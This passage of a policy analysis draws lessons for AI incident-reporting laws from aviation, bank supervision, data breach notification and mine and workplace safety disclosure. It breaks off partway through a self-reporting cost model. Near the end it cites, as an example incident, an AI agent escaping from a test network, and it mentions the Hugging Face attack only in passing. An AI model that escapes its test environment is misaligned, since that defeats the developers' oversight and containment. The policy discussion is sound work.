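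As of January 2026, the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* provision still contains the five categories. Supervisors' discretionary criticism has changed more. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed focusing this criticism on practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The OCC's 2026 report describes its main form of criticism, the "matter requiring attention", as a way to raise concerns about material financial risks. Examiners may find a shorter list of concerns easier to follow up, and that list would still include Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to interest rates. But some weaknesses in governance and risk management don't look like financial risks until they cause losses, when a regulator has less time to act.

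## Aviation: compulsory reports, protected reports and warnings not acted on

Supervisors recorded Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses months before it failed but did not make the bank fix them. Aviation regulators have also failed to act on warnings, even with much better information. Airlines, manufacturers and air traffic controllers must report many events that hurt nobody, pilots can report their own errors in confidence, and radar shows how close aircraft come to one another. There had been signs of danger from pilots, controllers and radar near Washington's Reagan National Airport before a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided there on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people.

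### Who reports what, and how fast

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but does not regulate airlines. Its notification rule, in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), requires an aircraft's operator to notify the nearest NTSB office immediately after an accident, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The operator must do the same after any of twelve listed kinds of incident, including a fire in flight, a flight control failure and an airliner landing on a taxiway. Most of the twelve need not hurt anyone.

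The first notice covers nine items, such as the aircraft's position, the number of people hurt and the nature of the event, so far as the operator knows them. The operator must also preserve the wreckage, flight recordings and internal documents, and a similar rule would be easy to apply to an AI agent's activity logs. A written report is due within 10 days of an accident. After a listed incident, the operator files one only if the NTSB asks.

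A manufacturer must report a defect to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, if it "determines" that the defect has caused or could cause one of a list of occurrences, such as a brake failure or certain fires. The duty can therefore arise before anything has gone wrong in flight. ARSA (2023), an association of aircraft repair stations, reprints the rule in its training material.

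Another extract from ARSA shows that the manufacturer's 24 hours to report start only when it has made that determination. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* outlines a process in which the company investigates a safety event before deciding whether to report it. A long investigation can therefore delay the deadline, as it can under the banks' 36-hour rule.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) puts the first duty to report on individuals. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other front-line staff must report events that pose a significant risk to safety. A companion regulation lists these events, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Staff have 72 hours to tell their employer, which has 72 hours after learning of the event to tell the national authority.

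Suppose an airliner approaching a European airport at 2,000 feet on 1 June receives a collision-avoidance command to climb and passes 300 feet above a helicopter. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the captain reports to the airline on 4 June and the airline reports to the authority on 7 June. The airline must also analyse the event. If it finds an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority preliminary results by 4 July, 30 days after the captain's report, and should normally send final results by 4 September. The authority must monitor the analysis and any corrective action.

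In the United States, the airline would have to notify the NTSB immediately if the climb was necessary to avoid a substantial risk of collision. Air traffic controllers must separately report certain events by the end of their shift, including suspected losses of the required distance between aircraft (NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026)).

| Who reports | To whom | Time allowed | Starts from |
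|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft operator | NTSB | Immediate | The accident or listed incident |
| US manufacturer | FAA | 24 hours | Its own determination |
| US air traffic controller | FAA | By the end of the shift | The event |
| European front-line worker | Usually the employer | 72 hours | Awareness of the event |
| European airline or other organisation | National authority | 72 hours | Its own awareness |

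### A closed list of events

The NTSB defines an "incident" broadly, as an event other than an accident that affects or could affect the safety of operations. If operators had to report every such event, each would have to decide how much danger was enough. The immediate-notice rule avoids most of these judgments by listing events that a mechanic or pilot can observe without estimating how much closer the aircraft came to a crash. Examples include debris leaving a turbine engine other than through the exhaust and more than half of the cockpit displays going blank.

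Aviation's list of reportable events leaves much less to argue about than the state AI laws' test of "materially increased catastrophic risk". A regulator can use repair records and flight data to check afterwards whether a listed event occurred, just as it can check whether harm occurred under a harm-based trigger. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a similar list of observable AI failures.

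Even the NTSB's list requires some judgment. An order from the collision-avoidance system is reportable only if following it was necessary to avert a "substantial risk" of collision, and a runway incursion is reportable only if someone had to take immediate corrective action. Both items concern near collisions, where there is no equipment failure to settle whether to report.

A closed list also misses dangerous incidents that fit none of its items. In the example, the collision-avoidance system gave the order at 2,000 feet. The system gives no such orders on a descending airliner below 900 feet, because it would produce too many false alarms near the ground. If the airliner had passed just as close to the helicopter at 500 feet, the item on collision-avoidance orders would not have applied, although the danger would have been at least as great.

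The list of reportable events therefore needs updating over time. The NTSB amended its notification rule in 1995, 2010 and 2015 without a new statute from Congress. Cal OES cannot amend California's definition of a critical safety incident in this way.

### Reports that nobody can use as evidence

A pilot who misreads an altitude and corrects the mistake ten seconds later may be the only person who knows about it. Compulsory reporting works poorly for such mistakes, because the authority can't tell when one goes unreported and the pilot has reason to fear punishment. The United States therefore also has the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is voluntary and open to pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

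A crash in December 1974 led to the creation of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at Denmark's aviation regulator. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit high ground, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier, according to NASA's histories of the system, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same ground after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear of it.

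The FAA and NASA set up ASRS in 1976. NASA runs it, so that reporters do not have to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Specialists screen each report and warn the people concerned if they find an urgent hazard. Analysts then combine accounts of the same event, remove names and add the report to a database that anyone can search. The FAA's own regulations forbid it to use these reports in enforcement actions, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes.

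Despite this protection, the FAA can still bring a case if it learns of the violation another way, such as from radar. Under long-standing FAA policy, a pilot who filed a report within 10 days can usually avoid the penalty if the violation was inadvertent. The policy gives pilots a personal reason to report promptly, including when they suspect someone else has noticed.

European law requires reports and protects the people who make them. Regulation 376/2014 allows reports to be used only for safety, not to assign blame. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. The regulation calls this a "just culture". The exceptions stop reckless pilots from escaping responsibility by reporting themselves, but people whose mistakes might look reckless to an investigator cannot be sure they are protected.

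These protections mainly cover individuals. AI incident laws put the duty to report on companies, which fear lawsuits and investors' reactions as well as fines, so aviation's experience with individual reporters may not fully apply. That experience is more directly relevant to whether an engineer tells the company about a failure.

### Denmark's experiment with confidentiality

Denmark offers unusually direct evidence of how confidentiality affects reporting, because it first weakened the confidentiality of aviation reports and then strengthened it. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish regulator to disclose the contents of reports. Operators criticized the regulator, and the country's accident investigators stopped sending it supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to Christensen.

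Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. From August that year, pilots, controllers and others had to report events that might have affected safety but had not led to an accident or a formally defined incident. The government could not prosecute people on the basis of their own reports, and officials could not disclose the reports. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that breaking the confidentiality rule is a punishable offence.

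*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to an international conference, gives the new system's first results. Reports of events in flight rose by more than 75% compared with the old system. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, including about 2,500 on flights and about 870 on air traffic control. Many of the air traffic control reports described types of event that nobody had reported before. The increase lasted, and Christensen counted 20,722 reports by late March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year.

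Part of the 75% rise may only have reversed the earlier fall. Suppose pilots had filed 1,000 reports in 1996 and 500 in 1998. A 75% increase from the lower figure would have brought the total to 875, still below the 1996 figure. Denmark's paper does not name the year it used for comparison, so the size of the real gain is uncertain.

Parliament introduced compulsion, confidentiality and freedom from punishment together, so their effects are also hard to separate. The halving of reports after 1997 is more informative about confidentiality, because the main change that year was that outsiders could read them. Without a comparison country, one can't rule out other causes, but the operators' complaints support the obvious explanation that outside access discouraged reporting.

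Reports could also lead to action. They revealed many cases in which aircraft had entered runways without permission or nearly done so. The regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002 aimed at operators, flying clubs and training schools, and its analysis traced most of the problem to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Christensen gives the number of these runway incursions in Danish private aviation for each year:

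| Year | Runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

Christensen reads the figures as a gradual improvement. The later decline is encouraging, but the number of reports more than doubled in the year after the campaign began, possibly because pilots had become better at recognising and reporting the problem. A count of reports depends on both how often something happens and how often people report it, so a regulator that judged an airport by the 2003 figure might have punished it for honest reporting.

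Christensen also listed weaknesses in the system. Officials had difficulty choosing the best response to a report, and he asked whether they were repeating old solutions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a silent manufacturer and an informed regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing knew about one relevant fault before the first crash but did not disclose it. After that crash, the FAA knew about a much more serious danger and let the aircraft keep flying.

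The fault concerned the angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's approved design included a cockpit alert on every aircraft to show when the left and right sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a software update three years later, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 final report on the aircraft. Boeing considered the fault harmless to safety, kept delivering aircraft, and told the FAA only after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018.

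The manufacturers' reporting rule probably did not require Boeing to speak sooner. The rule covers defects that the manufacturer determines have caused, or could cause, one of the listed occurrences. A missing alert does not itself start a fire or jam the controls, and Boeing had determined that it posed no danger. The FAA later concluded that the alert had not been necessary for certification, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. Boeing therefore departed from the design by delivering aircraft without a working alert, whether or not the reporting rule applied.

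Indonesia's investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, because the alert could have helped mechanics find a badly calibrated sensor. They also criticised an incomplete report by the crew who had flown the aircraft the night before. Those pilots had struggled with the same failure and landed safely, but their log entry left out the emergency procedure they had used and the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight.

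A 2017 report about the alert would not by itself have revealed the larger danger. A system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. The FAA knew by 7 November 2018 that a false reading could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. That day the agency issued an emergency order directing airlines to tell pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on new software.

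In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a correction, the 737 MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its decades of service. The FAA did not ground the aircraft because its officials expected the emergency order to reduce the danger until the new software was ready. That decision was defensible only if pilots could reliably carry out the procedure under stress. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the EU and others had acted.

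A wider reporting duty could have brought the broken alert to the FAA's attention in 2017, but it would not have changed the decision in December 2018, when the FAA already had the information and the power to stop the flights.

### Reagan National: thousands of close encounters

The helicopter in the 2025 collision was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, a published route. The airliner, American Airlines Flight 5342, was descending across the river towards runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern bank at the route's 200-foot limit would have been only about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal approach to that runway, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The route's design relied on pilots seeing and avoiding one another.

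After the crash, the NTSB gathered figures from several government and industry systems.

| Source | Period | What it recorded | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data | October 2021 to December 2024 | Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Radar data | October 2021 to December 2024 | Less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
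| Pilots' voluntary reports to airline programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 85 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 90 |
| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | Any event near the airport | 0 |

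The two figures of 85 match by coincidence, since one comes from radar and the other from pilots. The 15,214 total includes the 85 very close encounters. Many of the 15,214 were probably lawful, because a pilot who has another aircraft in sight may pass closer than radar rules would otherwise allow. The radar data do not show when pilots had the other aircraft in sight.

FlightGlobal reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy announced the 15,214 encounters in March 2025 and said they came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". But the final report identifies the source as radar data. Nobody had to decide to report those encounters, so neither fear of punishment nor a vague rule about when to report can explain why the warning went unused.

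Pilots reported far fewer close calls than radar recorded. A second set of radar data, from 2018 to early 2025, showed helicopters on two local routes coming within 500 feet of airliners 5.6 times a month on average, or about 67 times a year. Pilots reported about 18 close calls with helicopters a year through their airline programmes. The two counts cover different periods, and some pilots may have seen no danger to report, but the gap suggests that reports alone would have understated the problem.

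The relevant reports were also hard to find. Controllers filed 172,518 compulsory reports about the airport's airspace, and 90 of them, about one in 1,900, concerned close calls between helicopters and airplanes. Pilots and controllers had described problems resembling the later accident, including helicopters flying too high, missed radio messages, evasive turns near runway 33 and the difficulty of one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes, as one was doing on the night of the collision.

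### Why the warnings led nowhere

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave the Senate committee investigating the accident the NTSB's full analysis. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs American air traffic control, had many opportunities to identify the risk but failed to do so. FAA officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs.

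One reason is that nobody routinely added up the encounters. The FAA used one set of radar data mainly to study efficiency and the other to select individual events for review. It also had no standard definition of when two aircraft were too close, which made it hard to compare airports or notice a trend. Even the first counts after the crash conflicted, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the NTSB's data group.

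Analysts tracked how often collision-avoidance systems gave pilots instructions to avoid other aircraft. By that measure the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationally. But the danger on the approach to runway 33 lay below 900 feet, where descending aircraft get no such instructions. Flight 5342's crew heard only a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision. If the aircraft had narrowly missed each other, the airline's rules would not have required the pilots to report it.

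A separate FAA program automatically flagged risky encounters for human review. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a dangerous encounter could break none because pilots were allowed to keep their distance from other aircraft by sight.

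Warnings often did not reach the people best placed to act on them. An airliner's system can warn its crew about a helicopter without the helicopter's pilots knowing, and most helicopter operators were unaware that their aircraft had set off these alarms. One operator changed its procedures once it found out, which is good evidence, though from a single case, that telling the right party can work without any penalty. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing programme or request the FAA's data. Its aviation brigade had received no hazard reports from its pilots in the year before the crash.

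After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013 close to the site of the later accident, a working group of controllers at the airport recommended moving or removing that part of Route 4. It repeated the recommendation in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its specifications reserved that label for hazards on the ground. Price reports that some staff in the Air Traffic Organization feared retaliation for raising safety problems, which may have discouraged others from pressing for these changes.

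FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had carried it out for Washington. A duty to act, like a duty to notify, can therefore fail if nobody checks compliance. The FAA both ran the airspace and received the warnings about it, and this conflict of roles made such a failure more likely. A separate office within the FAA was supposed to oversee the air traffic organisation.

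The NTSB's accident page lists the probable cause as the FAA's placement of the route near a runway approach, its failure to review routes and data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations, along with other factors. Better notification would have addressed only some of these causes. No rule required the FAA to close Route 4 after a set number of close encounters, in the way that a low capital ratio can require a regulator to close a bank. The FAA removed the dangerous section from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision and more than eleven years after the near miss that first led controllers to ask for a change.

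The NTSB now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and notify everyone involved in a near collision while the data are still available. It also recommended an outside audit of whether air traffic facilities share safety information with airlines and helicopter operators. These changes would help outsiders notice a dangerous pattern and press the FAA about it, but the FAA would still decide whether to move a route.

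### Whether airlines learn from incidents

The collision is one case, chosen because it ended in disaster, and investigators knew afterwards which reports to look for. Studies of many airlines give a fairer idea of whether incidents lead to improvement.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compares each American airline's safety record at different times between 1990 and 2007, so that lasting differences between airlines, such as how cautious they are, do not distort the result. Airlines had fewer accidents after accidents of their own, after accidents at other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

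This matches what happened at Reagan National, where thousands of uneventful encounters may have persuaded people that the arrangement worked. It also weakens the case for collecting more reports of minor events, unless someone analyses them for dangers that the people involved did not recognise. Haunschild and Sullivan's earlier study, *Learning from Complexity* (2002), found that airlines learned more from accidents and incidents with varied causes, particularly if the airlines specialised in a narrow range of operations. Varied causes may force managers to look beyond the easy explanation that somebody made a mistake.

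Neither study isolates the effect of a duty to notify. An airline already knows about its own near miss and might have made the same changes without reporting it to the government. Researchers would need to compare similar airlines with and without the duty, which is difficult when the same rules bind the whole industry.

The long fall in airline deaths is even weaker evidence that reporting works, because too much else changed. The 1974 crash that led to ASRS also prompted the FAA to require airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Reporting alone therefore can't explain later reductions in that kind of accident. Airlines have also since adopted collision-avoidance systems, more reliable engines and better flight simulators.

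An EU law required member states to have compulsory, confidential reporting in place by July 2005, but legislators acknowledged in Regulation 376/2014 that the rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant over the previous decade. Reporting may still have helped. The rate was already low, which left little room for a visible fall, and without the reports it might have risen as traffic grew.

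## Data breaches and workplace safety: what publicity adds to a report

Unlike aviation's uniform rules, American rules on data breaches, mines and workplace safety covered some states or companies earlier than others, or left some out altogether, so researchers can compare those that had a rule with those that didn't. The rules also differ in who receives the information. A confidential notice informs only the regulator, while public disclosure also informs customers, workers, investors and journalists, who can put pressure on a company in ways that a regulator can't.

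### Laws that make companies tell their customers

The first data breach notification law took effect in California in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. A company that loses someone's personal information, such as a name together with a credit card number, must tell that person. Legislators expected this to reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can close accounts or freeze their credit, and companies may protect data better to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending one.

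Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, tested this with consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from all 50 states from 2002 to 2009. They compared the change in complaints after a state adopted a law with the change over the same period in other states, allowing for income, unemployment and other differences. In a working version, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. Their published estimate was 6.1%, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016).

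The 5.7% is a share of all reported identity theft, only some of which results from company breaches. Romanosky and colleagues attribute up to 30% of cases with a known cause to such breaches. If breaches caused 300 of every 1,000 thefts and the laws prevented 57 of those, breach-related theft fell by 19%. That is a large effect, given how many people ignore breach notices. The researchers cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored them, and report that fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted free credit monitoring. Either companies' own precautions produced much of the reduction, or the estimate is too high.

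The estimate also changed as the researchers collected more data. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that their 2008 draft, which used figures up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%. HP Labs Blog's *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quotes the draft's conclusion that the laws had "no statistically significant effect". Even in the later version, stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

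However, this kind of comparison may understate the laws' effect. A company has to follow the law of each state where affected customers live, so a national retailer that improved its security because of California's law would also have protected people in Alabama, which had no law until 2018. The two states' figures would then differ less, even though the law had worked.

### Later studies disagree

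Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, looked directly at breaches from 2005 to 2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or in the number of records companies lost, whichever type of law a state had. They also found that identity theft fell from 2005 to 2010, which agrees with Romanosky and colleagues, but did not change significantly over the whole period.

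Vaaler and Greenwood's finding of no change in breaches is hard to interpret, because researchers can count only the breaches that somebody discloses. The laws may have done nothing, or better security and fuller disclosure may have cancelled each other out. Suppose companies in one state have 100 breaches a year and disclose 50 of them. If a new law cuts breaches to 80 but makes companies disclose 64, the recorded number rises even though the true number has fallen. Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead for this reason.

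Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, reached the opposite conclusion. They also used the different dates on which states adopted their laws, but they followed individual companies and found significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. The fall was larger at companies that relied more on sensitive customer data. Fuller disclosure should have made breaches look more frequent, so a recorded fall is better evidence of the laws' effect than no recorded change. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled", which seems fair.

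### Notice to a regulator as well

Many states later required companies to notify the state attorney general or a similar regulator too. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) uses about twenty years of FTC complaints to estimate the separate effects of this and other provisions.

Kesari illustrates the basic comparison with Colorado, which adopted a law, and New Mexico, which had none at the time. Between 2006 and 2007, identity theft reports per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, the law prevented eight reports per 100,000 people. Because New Mexico may be a poor match, Kesari used synthetic control, which combines several states without the law into a weighted average that closely matches the adopting state's figures from before the law. The estimated effect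 is the difference between the adopting state and this average after adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify affected people | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| Right of affected people to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice even when the company judges the risk to be low | +4.9% |

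The result for regulators suggests that publicity is not the only thing that matters. The Kansas City Fed study, which used a different method, also linked notice to regulators with less identity theft. Unlike an ordinary customer, an attorney general can investigate a breach, recover money for victims and see that several companies have the same weakness.

Still, Kesari's figure does not show what confidential notice would achieve on its own, because companies in these states also had to tell their customers. The regulator therefore received reports about events that were already becoming public. Where a state introduced both duties at once, the estimate may include the effect of telling customers. Kesari accepts that his method can't identify why notice to a regulator helped. His data also cover only thefts that victims reported, and include few years before the laws changed for most states.

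The last row of the table suggests that more notice can be worse. Identity theft reports rose in states that require companies to send notices even when they conclude that customers face little risk. People who receive many harmless warnings may stop reading them, much as investigators may miss serious suspicious activity reports among trivial ones. Notices might also have prompted more people to report thefts that would have happened anyway, though Kesari found little evidence of this. The Kansas City Fed study found more identity theft in states that did excuse low-risk breaches, so the result in the last row is much less secure than the one on regulators.

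### Mine-safety records that the regulator had already published

A study of American mines comes closest to isolating the effect of publicity, because the publicity gave the regulator no new information. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice. Since 2000 it has published each mine's violations and injuries on its website, typically posting inspection results within 24 hours.

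In 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. It requires companies that own US mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to include serious safety violations in their annual and quarterly financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must generally file a separate notice with the SEC within four business days. By then the information has usually been on the Mine Safety and Health Administration's website for days.

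*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies under this duty with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. After the law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at the first group relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity at the coal mines also dropped, enough to add labour costs worth about 0.9% of revenue. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), made the same comparison and again found fewer citations and injuries.

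This result probably arose because the financial reports made the records easier for other people to find and connect with a company. MSHA already had the records, and the same safety rules applied to both groups of mines, so neither a better-informed regulator nor stricter rules can easily explain it. MSHA's website ranked only 54,506th among American websites by traffic, and it listed violations mine by mine, so an investor had to work out which mines belonged to which owner. The financial reports added up each owner's violations and showed them to people deciding whether to buy its shares.

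When a company filed a notice of imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, a loss of about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. Mutual funds also cut their holdings in quarters with such a notice, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. The reactions were stronger when a violation appeared in an SEC filing as well as on MSHA's website than when it appeared only on the website.

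Investors may not be the whole explanation, however. To write the financial report, head office had to collect every mine's safety records, which made it harder for senior managers to claim they didn't know a mine was dangerous. Some of them might have acted even if no investor had read the report. The study can't fully separate this effect from the effect of investors, but a confidential report to a regulator might also lead senior managers to act if they had to approve it.

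The main weakness is that Congress passed the law after the Upper Big Branch mine disaster. Public anger might have put more pressure on large, well-known mining companies than on small private ones, even without the new reports. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to all mines. The two groups responded to that law in the same way, and they had followed similar trends for the ten years before 2010. These checks make anger a less likely explanation, although Upper Big Branch was worse than the 2006 accidents and could have had a different effect.

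### Press releases about other people's violations

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules in most other American workplaces. In 2009 it adopted a policy of issuing a press release to local media and trade publications whenever violations led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used OSHA's $40,000 cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but the policy calls for a press release only about the first. Johnson could therefore compare what happened at other workplaces after fines just above and just below the cutoff. His sample included 150,000 inspections, according to *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*, a summary by the Brazilian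 institute IDP.

After a press release named one company, other companies' facilities complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. ProSales' *Study*, a trade-press account, reports a 73% improvement in compliance. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one release did. In his 2017 draft, he calls this effect on unnamed companies general deterrence, as distinct from the effect on the named company.

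A manager who reads about a neighbour's fine may fear bad publicity, or may simply be reminded that OSHA inspects and fines people. If the second explanation is right, press releases would work less well for an agency that rarely punishes anyone. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved mainly because they feared that their own workers might demand higher pay or leave if they learned that their workplace was dangerous. Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* gives some support to the idea that workers' influence matters, since it found fewer traumatic injuries in unionised coal mines between 1993 and 2010. The American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's study warns that weaker unions and the decline of local news could reduce the effect of press releases.

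The cutoff makes this comparison convincing, but only for fines near $40,000. A press release about a $2 million fine might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if other employers thought the case too extreme to resemble their own.

### What publicity costs in candour

In mines and other workplaces, government inspectors wrote most of the record that others later read, so an owner could not keep a citation from the public by leaving it out of a report. With incident reports, the company decides what to write and sometimes whether to report at all. If publicity hurts, the company can respond by preventing incidents or, usually more cheaply, by reporting fewer of them.

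There is less evidence on how publicity affects candour than on how it affects conduct. The Kansas City Fed study reports critics' concern that companies may withhold information that others could use against them, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that very few breach notification letters told customers which data had been compromised. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason, but carelessness or a wish to keep the letter simple would have the same result. Danish aviation provides more direct evidence, since the number of reports fell by half after outsiders gained access to them.

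Concealment could also explain part of the improvement at the mines. Owners report injuries to MSHA, so part of the 13% fall might come from injuries they stopped reporting. The fall in citations is harder to explain this way because inspectors issue them. Inspectors could have favored listed companies by recording serious violations as minor ones, which owners don't have to include in their financial reports. But Christensen and colleagues found no increase in citations for minor violations, so the mines probably did become safer.

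### What applies to AI incident reports

The state laws and the EU's AI Office keep AI incident reports confidential, so the reports will not reach the groups that applied most of the pressure in these studies. Investors could react to mine violations because financial reports connected each one with an owner. California's anonymized summary will give investors, customers and employees no reason to treat one developer differently from another.

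Kesari's result is more encouraging for confidential notice, but it involves attorneys general who could investigate and sue. Illinois sends its ordinary reports to an official with those powers. Cal OES has much weaker powers, and its reports may be more comparable to the records on MSHA's website before 2010, which were accurate but had less effect than they could have had.

Johnson's finding may apply only partly to AI developers. A press release about one employer's violation reaches hundreds of others in the area who had not been thinking about it. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they already follow one another's failures closely, as the run of disclosures after the Hugging Face attack showed, so they would learn less from a public notice. But pressure from workers might be stronger than in a factory, because AI researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor. Pressure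 from investors would be weaker at a developer whose shares are not publicly traded, since its managers would not see the share price fall the next morning.

Having few companies and rare incidents also makes it hard to tell whether an AI law works. If developers reported 20 incidents one year and a new law cut the true rate by 11%, as at the mines, they would report about 18 the next year. But a count that averages 20 often varies by four or five from year to year by chance, so nobody could tell whether the law had caused the drop. Christensen and colleagues could detect an 11% effect because they had records from many mines over more than a decade.

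Another difference is that a full account of how an agent escaped from a test network could help attackers or reveal how a developer trains its models, while a citation for poor ventilation contains nothing valuable to a rival mine. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but not to hide the whole event. The state could name the company and publish the date, the kind of failure, who was affected and whether the company had fixed the problem. In July, OpenAI disclosed several of these facts about the Hugging Face attack without explaining how to repeat it.

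Publishing developers' own reports would put the most pressure on those that report honestly. OSHA avoided this problem because its press releases publicised violations that its own inspectors had found. An AI regulator could keep a developer's report confidential, investigate it and publish its own findings, including any failure to report. Cal OES might have few findings to publish because it has no duty to investigate.

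## Why a company would report, and why it might prefer not to know

A developer that reports honestly may attract questions, lawsuits and bad publicity that a silent competitor avoids. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) mathematically models a similar choice faced by people who have done something harmful and can either admit it or hope to escape notice.

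In their model, a person who reports pays a certain penalty, r. A person who stays silent has a probability p of being caught, and then pays a larger penalty, s. Silence costs p × s on average, so the person reports if

r ≤ p × s.

Suppose a factory owner has a 10% chance of being fined $100,000 for an illegal discharge. Staying silent costs the owner $10,000 on average, so the owner will confess if the fine for confessing is $10,000 or less. If the government sets that fine at exactly $10,000, the discharge costs the owner as much as before, so deterrence does not weaken. Inspectors also save the time they would have spent on people who confess. Kaplow and Shavell accept that the cost of processing reports can cancel this saving.

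### Applying the model to the state AI laws

Kaplow and Shavell's r and s are both punishments for the harmful act. The state AI laws fine a company only for failing to report an incident, not for having one, so r as Kaplow and Shavell define it is zero. A company that reports can still lose customers, and its report can help someone sue it. The example below extends the model by counting such losses as r.

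- **r, the cost of reporting.** Assume that a report has a 1% chance of leaking and that a leak would lose the company a $50 million contract, so r averages $500,000.
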